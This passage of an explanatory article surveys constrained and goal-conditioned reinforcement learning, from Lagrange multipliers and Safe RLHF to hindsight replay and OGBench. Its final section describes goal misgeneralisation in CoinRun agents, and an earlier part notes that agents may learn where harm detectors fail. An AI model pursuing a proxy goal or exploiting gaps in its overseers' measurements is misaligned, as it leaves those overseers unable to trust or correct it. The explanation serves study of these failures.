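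Now suppose the guard receives a reward of 1 for each step in the corridor and a fixed reward for each step in a room. If both rooms give less than 1, the guard does best by returning to the corridor at every opportunity, so it spends only half its time in the rooms instead of the required two thirds. If either room gives more than 1, the guard does best by staying in the room with the higher reward. If both give exactly 1, all behaviour is equally good.

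Knowing the right multiplier isn't enough to identify the best policy. With λ = 6, the Lagrangian for the two routes equals 5.5, the best achievable return, for every p, so maximizing it doesn't determine which p to use. Szepesvári's post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play still does once the opponent adapts.

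Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making λ part of the state. During training, the policy learns the best behaviour for each of many values of λ. Once deployed, the agent keeps updating λ as in step 3 above. The lava character would then take the fast route about once in four episodes without flipping a coin, because λ records how far it has gone over or under the limit. They proved that the long-run averages satisfy every limit with probability 1 if some policy meets all the limits with room to spare and some technical conditions hold. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest gap between a constrained reward at one step and its threshold.

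For each value of λ, the agent maximises an ordinary reward, so a defender of the reward hypothesis can claim that reward was enough once the state included the right information. This is compatible with Szepesvári's claim that a constrained problem can't be turned into an ordinary one with the *same* states and actions. But the designer still has to supply the limit, which is now part of the rule for updating λ.

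The task has also changed slightly, because the original limit applied to the average over possible episodes, while the new agent meets the limit on average over one long history. If each player meets a fresh copy of the character for a single episode, and λ starts at 0, every copy takes the fast route and burns.

### Constraints or penalties?

People who train neural networks outside reinforcement learning also usually handle requirements by adding penalties with fixed weights. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements.

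They first note that the penalised problem may have a different solution from the constrained one. In their example, the goal is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1, with x between 0 and π/2. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. With a penalty of c × sin x, the minimum is at π/2 if c is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 if c is above 1, which is stricter than necessary. If c is exactly 1, 0 and π/2 tie. This resembles the two routes, except that here the correct solution is not among the tied ones.

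The same thing happens on the lava map if the designer rules out choosing between routes at random and adds a middle route that touches lava in a quarter of episodes and earns 5. The middle route is now the best feasible choice. With a penalty of w, it is worth 5 − 0.25w, which beats the safe route's 4 only if w is below 4. But the fast route is then worth more than 6, so no penalty makes the middle route the best choice.

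Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalty weights take a lot of work to tune, as the search over 343 combinations has already illustrated. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty. They concede that a finer search might have found a good weight. Still, a poor step size usually just slows training, while a poor penalty weight changes the problem being solved. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time in this experiment, much less than another run would have added.

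They also argue that penalties make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising the lava limit from 25% to 30% is a visible change that others can question. Lowering the penalty from 7 to 5 looks like routine tuning, but in the example it changes the character's behavior from never touching lava to always touching it.

The multiplier has limits, however. In the cosine example, the plain multiplier method fails to converge, and Ramirez and colleagues reached the right answer only by damping the multiplier's updates, which adds another setting to tune. When a program estimates the constraint from small batches of data, noise keeps the multiplier moving. If no policy can meet the constraint, the multiplier often grows without end, though the designer can at least take that growth as a warning. A model that satisfies a constraint in training may also violate it on new data,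 a problem that penalties share.

*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) chose penalties for these reasons, citing unstable training and failures to converge with multipliers in deep networks. But its penalty applies only when a value leaves its permitted range. For the two routes, the equivalent is

4 + 6p − w × max(0, p − 0.25)

For any w above 6, this is highest at exactly p = 0.25, so a penalty on the *excess* does single out the wanted policy. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism. The designer still has to supply the limit, and the excess depends on an average over many episodes, so the penalty can't be an ordinary per-step reward.

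A fixed penalty makes sense when the designer knows how many points the unwanted event should subtract. If touching lava merely wastes some of the player's time, worth perhaps 3 points, the fast route is still worth 7 and the character should always take it, so a limit of 25% would only make the game worse.

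## How well do constraints work in training?

When a designer limits an agent's contact with lava, training should find the right penalty, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. But the designer still has to express the limit in numbers, and the multiplier, which sets the size of the penalty, has to settle at a useful value while the agent is still learning. Roy and colleagues worked on both problems with their game character.

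### Limits as frequencies

A constrained Markov decision process sets a threshold on the discounted sum of costs, a quantity few people understand intuitively. In a long episode, a threshold of 0.1 allows the agent to be in lava on about 1% of steps if γ is 0.9, but on only 0.1% if γ is 0.99. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers first had to train an agent without constraints to find out what costs were normal.

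Their solution is the *indicator cost*, which is 1 on a step where a particular behaviour occurs and 0 on any other step. The expected discounted cost is then

J_C(π) = Z × P(behaviour)

Here Z is 1 + γ + γ² + … up to the end of the episode, and P is the probability that the behaviour occurs on a step, with later steps counting for less. Dividing the threshold by Z turns it into a frequency, so the designer can limit lava contact to at most 1% of steps. The algorithm estimates this frequency with an undiscounted average over recent steps. A requirement is also easy to turn into a limit on the opposite behaviour. For example, "look at the marker 90% of the time" becomes a limit of 10% on not looking.

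However, an agent can meet a limit on how frequently something happens by making the episode longer. A character that spends two of its 100 steps in lava breaks a 1% limit, but it can meet the limit by wandering harmlessly for another 100 steps before it reaches the target. Only the discount on later rewards discourages this.

### Multipliers that grow too large

If an agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a limit, an ordinary multiplier can grow so large that each update changes the policy drastically. Roy and colleagues therefore *normalise* the multipliers:

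λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Training now adjusts the numbers z and keeps a₀ constant. The main reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀, so the weights add up to 1. With one constraint and a₀ at 0, the multiplier of 6 from the two-route example becomes weights of 6/7 on lava and 1/7 on the reward. The ratio is still 6 to 1, but neither weight can exceed 1.

In one experiment, an agent trained for 7.5 million steps under an impossible limit, never touching the ground, before the limit was replaced with one it could meet. With ordinary multipliers, the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. With normalised multipliers, training remained stable. Even then, while an impossible limit is in force, its weight approaches 1 and leaves almost no weight for the reward.

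### Five limits at once

In the Arena, a small map, the character had to reach a target under five limits:

| Behaviour | Highest share of steps |
|---|---|
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy | 1% |
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |

Agents trained with one limit at a time for 3 million steps met the limit and solved the task, although avoiding lava made the task much harder to learn than avoiding jumps did. Agents trained with all five limits for 10 million steps met the limits but failed entirely at the main task. They settled on a trivial behaviour and could hardly change it without breaking a limit.

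The normalised weights help explain this. If a₀ is 0 and z has reached 3 for all five constraints, each constraint has a weight of about 0.20 and the reward has a weight of about 0.01.

Roy and colleagues then added a sixth constraint, which required the character to reach the target in at least 99% of episodes. With this *success constraint*, the agents met all five limits and also reached the target. However, success is a sparse signal, so the researchers also let the main reward, which includes small amounts for progress, borrow the success constraint's weight:

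weight on the main reward = max(λ₀, λ_success)

This is called a *bootstrap constraint*. In the example above, if z for success is also 3, the main reward's weight rises to about 0.17. Agents learned the task much faster with this constraint. Once they succeed often enough, λ_success falls, and λ₀ can take over again when they also meet the other limits.

None of the 343 hand-weighted rewards in the earlier search handled even three requirements. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each of those agents trained for only 3 million steps, and some might have succeeded with more. But the 343 runs together took more than a billion steps.

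The researchers also tried the method on OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. They dropped the speed limit, tightened the lava limit to 0.1% and required the agent to succeed in 80% of episodes. The agent completed the task and met all four limits, but training took up to 50 million steps, partly because of the map's size. In the Arena, though, an agent trained without limits had learned the task very quickly, but it broke all five limits.

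### Violations while the agent is learning

The bootstrap constraint lets the agent break limits while it learns a good policy. This does no harm in a game, where players see only the trained character, but a robot that learns in a factory can hurt someone early in training. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without experiencing them.

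Early work on constraints with neural networks tried to keep agents within their limits throughout training. *Constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), published in 2017, makes small changes to the policy and uses a linear approximation of each cost to predict whether a change will break a limit. It calculates a new penalty weight at every update instead of adjusting the old one. In theory, the policy exceeds its limits only slightly, if at all, after each update.

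*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Safety Gym to test how well constraints work in training. Safety Gym has 18 simulated control tasks whose layouts change in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path. Ray, Achiam and Amodei were surprised to find that Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) performed poorly compared with ordinary Lagrange multipliers.

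"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends measuring the finished policy's return, whether that policy meets its limits, and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Suppose an agent spends 20% of its first 2 million steps in lava and 1% of the next 8 million. The finished policy meets a 1% limit, but the cost rate is 4.8%, or 480,000 steps in lava. A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero can't prevent these early violations, because it grows only after the agent has broken the limit.

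Ray and colleagues also discuss the objection that constraints only replace one specification problem with another, since a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward. They reply that an algorithm can learn costs from human data, as it can learn rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product would be little help in training a robot to assemble another, but the robot should avoid hitting people whatever it is building.

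### Robots with fewer rewards

Reward functions for walking robots often have more than ten terms, and tuning them can take months. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used only three terms, for following a velocity command, using little torque and moving smoothly. They specified the rest of the behavior with eleven constraints. Six limited how often something happened, such as a joint leaving its permitted range, and five limited averages, such as the average speed of a foot while it touches the ground.

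Instead of a multiplier, they add a *barrier* to the objective for each constraint:

log(d − J_C) / t

This term changes little while the cost is well below the limit d and falls steeply as the cost approaches it. A larger t concentrates the effect near the limit. Since the logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds d, the algorithm temporarily raises d to just above the current cost. If the robot's body touches the ground on 40% of steps and the real limit is 2.5%, the temporary limit is 40.05%. The algorithm then lowers the temporary limit as the robot improves.

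The researchers used the method to train seven simulated robots weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. Between robots, they retuned only one reward weight, though they also had to adapt some limits, such as how high a foot should rise. Two of the robots then walked over stairs, slippery hills and loose planks in the real world. In about 25 minutes of data from one robot, joint angles were out of range 0.7% of the time, well below the limit of 2.5%.

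Kim and colleagues tuned a 12-term reward for one robot and reused it unchanged on another that was twice as heavy. The second robot walked poorly, whereas the version with constraints transferred well. But the original robot followed commands more accurately with the 12-term reward, with an error of 0.36 compared with 0.50 for the constrained version. Good reward design still mattered with constraints, because the constrained version reached 0.37 only after the researchers changed the formula for one of its three rewards and retuned the weights.

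*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot without a reward. The robot has six telescopic legs and must stand up from a random pose. The constraints require it to end up level and within 0.001 radians and 1 millimetre of the target pose. They also require it never to fall or touch the floor with its body, and to keep its hip joints below 2 radians per second. The multipliers balance these constraints during training.

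The designers in these projects still had to set many numbers:

| | Kim and colleagues, reward only | Kim and colleagues, with constraints | Ishihara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward terms, each with a weight | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Constraints, each with a limit | 0 | 11 | 5 kinds, with 12 limits for the pose alone |
| Main settings for handling constraints | 0 | 2 | 2 |

By this count, constraints don't reduce the number of choices, and the table leaves out the permitted ranges for joints and posture. But the choices are easier, because a designer can read a motor's maximum speed from the robot's description file and decide that a foot should rise seven centimetres, but can't tell from the robot whether a reward weight should be 100 or 10,000. In a small example by Kim and colleagues, fixing three faults in a robot's gait took three rounds of tuning with constraints and nine with rewards.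 They chose the tuning steps themselves, so the example illustrates the difference but doesn't reliably measure it.

Ishihara and colleagues also tried five hand-written rewards, and none got the robot to its target pose in simulation. A policy trained on just the pose and fall constraints reached it, though the researchers don't claim that no reward could work. With all five kinds of constraint, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses, although the simulated robot's body touched the floor 0.6% of the time on average, above the limit of zero. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since two established methods for constrained training failed to learn the task.

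Constraints alone suit tasks with a clear point of completion. "Walk as fast as possible" has no such point, and once a robot satisfies all its constraints, the objective doesn't favour a better policy over a merely acceptable one.

### Helpfulness as reward, harm as cost

A language model needs to refuse to help with crimes without refusing so much that it becomes useless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treated this as a constrained problem, with helpfulness as the reward and a limit on harm as the constraint.

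Crowdworkers compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. Separating the questions made people agree more often, 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. One network then learned a reward r from the helpfulness data, and another learned a cost c that should be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The objective was to

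maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where x is the prompt, y the answer and d a number that sets how strict the limit is. Dai and colleagues originally wanted the cost of every answer to be at or below zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average.

When costs can be negative, safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If the limit d is 0 and three answers have costs of −3, −3 and +5, the average is about −0.3, so the model meets its limit even though one answer in three is harmful. An indicator cost, which records only whether each answer is harmful, would have given a rate of 33%.

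"Safe RLHF" started from a small model, Alpaca-7B, and ran the whole process three times. From the second round on, researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. According to human raters, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model also became more helpful. The new prompts and feedback probably account for some of the improvement.

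A comparison with fixed penalty weights better isolates the constraint's effect. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved results on one aim at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved results on both, but less than the multiplier did. GPT-4, rather than people, judged these answers.

*Safe RLHF* does not guarantee that the finished model meets its limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind had only experimental support, and it proposes two algorithms and proves that they converge.

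Even when the algorithm converges, a constraint limits only the harm that is measured. The cost network correctly classified 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two. Missed violations make an agent look safer than it is. If a detector misses one lava step in five, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%, and the gap can grow much larger if the agent learns where the detector fails. False alarms can make a limit impossible to meet. If the detector flags 5% of harmless steps, even an agent that never steps in lava will exceed a limit of 1%. These errors don't cast doubt on the fall to 2.45%, because it was measured with human labels rather than the cost network.

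### Limits with group scoring

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a popular way to train reasoning models, doesn't use a value network. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found that this division interferes with the multipliers.

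Suppose the character makes eight attempts from the same starting point. One reaches the target and four touch lava, so the standard deviations are 0.33 for success and 0.5 for lava. The weights are 0.6 on success and 0.4 on lava. If the algorithm combines reward and cost before dividing, each one's influence depends on its weight times its standard deviation:

success: 0.6 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

lava: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

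The two now count equally, although success was supposed to count one and a half times as much, and the balance will be different in the next group. Constrained GRPO therefore standardises the reward and each cost separately, then applies the weights. The result no longer matches the original Lagrangian exactly, but raising a multiplier has a more predictable effect.

On a small grid with lava and a battery to recharge, this made training more stable, and the agent used its 1% allowances where they helped it reach the goal. Combining first cut the lava rate almost to zero early in training, even though the multipliers were small.

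A harder test used a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Girgis and colleagues limited three kinds of driving error to 1% of training scenes each, then tested the model on difficult real scenes and on artificial ones in which the car starts slightly off course:

| Share of scenes without the error | Target | Real scenes, before | Real scenes, after | Artificial scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
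| Collision that was the car's fault | 99% | 95.3% | 95.7% | 85.3% |
| Leaving the drivable area | 99% | 78.9% | 92.8% | 83.0% |
| Driving in the wrong direction | 99% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 89.7% |

Constrained GRPO raised the overall driving score on the real scenes from 0.65 to 0.77, while training directly on that score lowered it to 0.61. The score multiplies its safety terms, so a single violation reduces it to zero and the agent learns little from the rest of the drive. An older method with multipliers and a value network reached 0.74 on the real scenes and did slightly better than Constrained GRPO on the artificial ones. Still, the model trained with Constrained GRPO missed all three targets in both sets of test scenes.

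Girgis and colleagues also trained models of three sizes to solve school maths problems in as few words as possible, with limits on wrong answers and formatting errors. They required 75% correct answers from the smallest model, 90% from the middle one and 95% from the largest, because no policy can meet a limit beyond the model's ability. All three models met their limits in training but scored 71%, 80% and 89% on the test problems. With a rival method that standardises each reward separately but sets no limits, the largest model's answers were half as long, but only 77% were correct.

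The designer has to know roughly what the model can do before choosing a limit. Girgis and colleagues warn that a single infeasible constraint can stall progress on all the others, and they suggest that future methods could tighten limits gradually during training.

### Written rules

Developers also train language models on rules written in ordinary language. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. A firm rule resembles a constraint with a threshold of zero, because no amount of helpfulness is supposed to make up for breaking it. But the constitution has no cost function that counts violations and no multiplier that adjusts with the count.

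A rule's effect in training depends on how the developer turns it into feedback. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from written principles. Girgis and colleagues point out that such training typically combines helpfulness and harmlessness into a single reward. The model can then trade one for the other, even if the principles forbid it.

A developer could turn a written rule into a numerical limit by having a judge mark each answer that breaks the rule and capping the share of marked answers. The judge's mistakes would matter as much as the cost network's did in *Safe RLHF*. Rare violations would also be hard to control. If a model breaks a rule once in a million answers, a batch of 2,000 has only a 0.2% chance of containing a violation, so violations would almost never affect the multiplier.

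## What is gained and lost when the agent is given a goal to reach?

A game character usually has to reach several places, such as an energy source in the north, a bridge where it meets the player, and its home. Training a separate agent for each task would be wasteful, since each would have to learn to walk and to recognise lava. A *goal-conditioned policy* instead takes the desired outcome, or goal, as an input. It is written π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g, and the designer can change the task after training by changing g.

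*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1993 paper by Kaelbling for the basic setup of goal-reaching RL. Each goal comes with a test that a program can apply to any state, such as whether the character is on a particular square. A goal can specify only part of the state, such as being anywhere on the eastern edge. A common reward is −1 for every step until the state passes the test, so the agent does best by reaching the goal quickly.

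The value estimate Q(s, a) also takes the goal as an input and becomes Q(s, a, g). On a map with 100 squares, 100 possible targets and four moves, there are 40,000 values to estimate. According to *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), Schaul and colleagues showed in 2015 that a single neural network can learn such values together, and that the resulting policy can cope with situations it hasn't met.

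### Learning from a failed run

The reward is still sparse. A character that never finds its target gets −1 on every step, whatever it does. *Hindsight experience replay* gets around this by treating the place where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal. Suppose the designer sends the character to the north-east corner, and after 20 steps it is standing by a rock in the south. The agent can still use that run to learn how to reach the rock.

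1. The agent plays an episode with a goal, here the corner.
2. The algorithm stores every step with that goal and its reward, which is −1 all 20 times.
3. It picks another goal from the places the agent did reach, here the rock.
4. It stores the same 20 steps again with the rock as the goal and recalculates the rewards. The first 19 are still −1, but the last is 0.
5. The agent trains on a mixture of both versions and plays again.

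Swapping the goal is legitimate because the goal affects which moves the agent chooses but not what those moves do. A step east from a given square leads to the same place whatever the character's goal is. The training algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from moves that a different policy chose, since a character heading for the rock might have taken another route. The designer must also supply a way to find, for any state, a goal which that state satisfies. On the map, this goal is the character's position.

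Early in training, the agent learns to reach nearby places that it ends up in by chance. As it improves, it travels further, so its practice goals get harder without anyone designing a curriculum.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried hindsight replay on a row of switches. Each move flips one switch, and the agent has to match a random target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an ordinary agent practically never succeeds, and encouraging it to explore doesn't help because it can't visit enough of them. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 switches on its own and up to 50 with hindsight replay.

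They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm got no reward for partial progress. Without hindsight, the algorithm solved none of the three tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting new states led to some progress only on sliding. With hindsight, it solved all three almost perfectly. To make lifting easier, they began half the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table.

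In the puck task, substitute goals worked best when they came from later in the same episode and there were four or eight of them for each real goal. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the data concerned goals the agent had been given.

Hindsight replay helped even when the researchers cared about only one target, though the agent learned faster if it trained on many. When they replaced the sparse reward with simple rewards based on distance to the target, the arm solved none of the tasks, with or without hindsight. In some of these runs it learned not to touch the box, because a push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. These rewards replaced the test for success, whereas potential-based shaping adds to it, so the result doesn't count against shaping in general.

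The lifting policy also ran on a real robot without further training and succeeded in two of five trials. The simulator had always supplied the box's exact position, while the real robot estimated it from a camera. After retraining in simulation with random errors of about a centimetre, the policy succeeded in all five trials.

### Learning which steps lead where

*Contrastive reinforcement learning* does not use even the −1. It trains on a simpler task, in which the model is given a step from one recording and must pick which of several states came later in that recording.

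One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns a goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The score f(s, a, g) is minus the distance between the two lists. For each step, the algorithm takes one state from later in the same trajectory, g⁺, and others from different trajectories, and minimises

−log( exp f(s, a, g⁺) / Σ exp f(s, a, gⱼ) )

where the sum covers all the candidates, including the right one. If the right state is at distance 1 and two wrong ones are at distance 3, the fraction is 0.79 and the loss 0.24. If all three are equally far away, the fraction is a third and the loss 1.10. Training therefore pulls each step towards the places it leads to and pushes it away from the rest. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the requested goal. At a junction, the character takes the move whose list lies nearest to the target's.

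The networks in this field had usually been small, with two to five layers. Wang and colleagues used up to 1,024 layers, with standard techniques from image recognition to keep the networks trainable. They measured how many steps out of 1,000 the agent spent near its goal. Compared with four layers, deeper networks did 2 to 5 times better at moving objects with an arm, over 20 times better in long mazes for a four-legged robot, and over 50 times better on some tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios come from very low starting scores, since a fiftyfold improvement is possible only if the four-layer agent spent at most 20 of the 1,000 steps near its goal. But the humanoid's behaviour also changed. With 4 layers it fell over or threw itself at the target, with 16 it walked there upright, and with 256 it learned to vault a wall in a maze.

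The improvement came in jumps, at 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. This seems to be partly because depth changes what the value network learns. In a maze where the agent has to start by moving away from the goal, the 4-layer network's value estimates depended on straight-line distance to the goal, even through the wall, while the 64-layer network's followed the corridors. Depth didn't help the conventional algorithms that Wang and colleagues tried, including two with hindsight replay.

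### Learning from recordings alone

Goals also suit *offline* learning, where the agent has a fixed set of recordings and can't practise. The recordings need no rewards, because every state in them can serve as a goal. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this, with 85 datasets in 8 types of environment, from mazes to drawing. An agent has to learn from aimless or clumsy behaviour how to get from any state to any other, and is then tested on five goals per task.

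Many of the tasks require *stitching*. If one recording goes from the river to the bridge and another from the bridge to the castle, the agent should be able to go from the river to the castle, though nobody ever did. Here are the best results from the six methods that Park and colleagues tested:

| Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 96% |
| Same robot, giant maze | 65% |
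| Same robot, giant maze, short recordings only | 2% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 89% |
| Same humanoid and maze, from camera images | 1% |
| Arm, arranging one cube | 68% |
| Arm, arranging two cubes | 40% |
| Arm, arranging four cubes | 0% |

Park and colleagues included very hard tasks to leave room for later methods to improve. No method was best on every task. The method that did best in most of the mazes picks a nearby subgoal and then an action to reach it, but it succeeded only 15% of the time with a single cube.

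Training an agent to reach goals can lead it to mistake a lucky outcome for a reliable route. One maze tests for this with teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of them a dead end. If a method assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, a recording of a lucky trip will teach it that the teleporter always leads to the target. One such method steered a simple point through an ordinary maze 86% of the time, but through a maze of the same size with teleporters only 4% of the time. Another method succeeded 45% of the time in both mazes.

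Wang and colleagues found little sign that deeper networks help on OGBench. This is puzzling, because in another of their experiments a deep network that collected none of its own data still beat a shallow one, as long as a third, deep network collected the data for both.

Researchers now also use the benchmark with ordinary rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) fixes one goal per task, adds the matching rewards to the recordings and tests standard reward-maximising methods on them.

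### Asking for a trade-off

A goal can be a combination of scores as well as a place. Suppose the designer scores each crossing for speed and safety, the only possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the designer wants the third. All three lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes for which no possible alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another.

No weighting of the two scores will select the balanced outcome, (0.4, 0.4). With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the three outcomes are worth w, 1 − w and 0.4, and one of the first two is always worth at least 0.5. If the balanced outcome were (0.6, 0.6), equal weights would select it, but here the front bends inwards, so weighting can select only its ends.

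A coin flip between the first two outcomes averages (0.5, 0.5), which is good enough for a designer who cares only about averages. It can fall short in drug discovery, where a chemist who needs one molecule that both binds to its target and resembles a usable drug gains nothing from two molecules with one property each.

Roy, Bacon and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design*, let the user ask for the balance directly. A *GFlowNet* is a model that builds an object piece by piece and learns to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward, so a molecule with a reward of 0.8 should turn up twice as often as one with 0.4. The user supplies a direction d in the space of scores, and a molecule with scores r meets the goal if

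(r · d) / (‖r‖ ‖d‖) ≥ c

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two. For the direction (1, 1), it is 1 for the outcome (0.4, 0.4) and 0.71 for the other two, so only the balanced outcome meets a threshold c of 0.9. A molecule that meets the goal receives a reward equal to the sum of its scores, here 0.8, and any other receives 0. Using the sum gives (0.4, 0.4) a higher reward than (0.1, 0.1), which points in the same direction. Since this reward is sparse, the model also learns by hindsight, treating a molecule that missed its goal as a success for the direction of its actual scores.

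The rival model took weights as its input and earned the weighted sum. The first two objectives were predicted binding to a protein and a standard score for drug-likeness. A third was ease of synthesis, and a fourth penalised heavy molecules. The table gives the correlation between what the user requested and the scores that came out, and the distance from points on the ideal front to the nearest molecule, where lower is better:

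| Objectives | Correlation, weights | Correlation, goals | Distance, weights | Distance, goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.961 | 0.088 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.909 | 0.218 | 0.199 |
| 4 | 0.612 | 0.893 | 0.370 | 0.303 |

With two objectives, weights reached the front slightly better, though the gap is small and each figure averages only three training runs. Goals gave the user more control throughout, and the advantage grew with the number of objectives. The correlation used to measure control slightly favours goals, because a direction specifies particular proportions and a weight doesn't. But when parts of the space were blocked off to make the front bend inwards, the model with weights produced results concentrated near the ends, as the arithmetic predicts, while the model with goals still covered the middle.

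### Changing the reward on request

The policy can also take the reward's weights as an input, as in the reward-conditioned method of Nauman and colleagues. They use it mainly to learn one task faster, but it also lets the designer adjust the agent's behaviour after training. They tested trained agents, with no further learning, on variations such as different running speeds, different standing heights and gentler movements. An agent trained only on the normal reward averaged 0.26 on these variations. The reward-conditioned agent averaged 0.58, close to the score of an agent trained on the variations with three times as much experience.

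The agent did worse the further a request was from the normal task, presumably because it had only ever acted under the normal reward. In the first lava example, a character with a penalty of 1 crosses the lava. If the designer later sets the penalty input to 3, the character needs to know about a detour it has hardly ever taken. Exploring under other penalties would help, but in Nauman and colleagues' experiments such exploration lowered performance on the normal task.

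### What a goal leaves out

A goal specifies what the agent should achieve and leaves open how it gets there. With a reward of −1 for every step before arrival, the four-step route through the lava earns −3 and the six-step detour earns −5, so a character trained only to reach its destination will go through the lava every time. The humanoid that threw itself at the target was also meeting its objective, which was to be near the target. The designer can include some requirements on behaviour in the goal, for instance by specifying that the character should be at the target with full health. This works only if bad behaviour leaves a trace in the final state. A trampled flower bed is still there at the end, so a goal that includes the state of the flowers can cover it. A near miss with a guard leaves no trace, and in such cases the designer needs a penalty or a constraint as well.

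In OGBench, a goal is an entire state, which is convenient because any recorded state can be used as one. But a designer who wants the character to be at the bridge would also have to specify the position of every enemy.

Some goals are impossible. If the target is inside a wall, every action earns −1 forever, so all policies are equally good and the character has no reason even to move close to it. Roy and colleagues had this problem with molecules, because there may be no molecule with the requested balance of objectives. In those cases their model produced more or less random molecules, which are easy to filter out but waste effort. The researchers therefore kept a table of which directions seemed feasible and trained less often on the others. But the table grows exponentially with the number of objectives. At ten levels per objective, two objectives need 100 entries and four need 10,000.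 *Pretraining Generative Flow Networks with Inexpensive Rewards for Molecular Graph Generation* (2025) mentions a later method, Retrospective Backward Synthesis, that addresses the sparse rewards in such models.

Finally, the system needs a way to detect success. In a simulator this is a line of code, but a robot usually needs a classifier, and even small error rates can do more damage than expected. Suppose a robot succeeds on 10% of its attempts, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of successes and 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, it labels 95 real successes and 45 failures as successes, so about a third of the attempts the robot learns from as successes are actually failures.

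### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when the test for success is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with obstacles and enemies in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

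This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent stayed competent but acted as if it were maximising a different reward. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was specified correctly, and the agent scored badly on it.

Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will often bump into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, this small difference could plausibly have come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

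In another experiment, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Nothing in its training determined whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. In a different game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and it trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

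It isn't clear that such an agent has a single wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's value network gave high values to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, and the highest when the agent was next to the final wall. When they made that wall permeable, the policy took the agent straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the position the value network rated highest.

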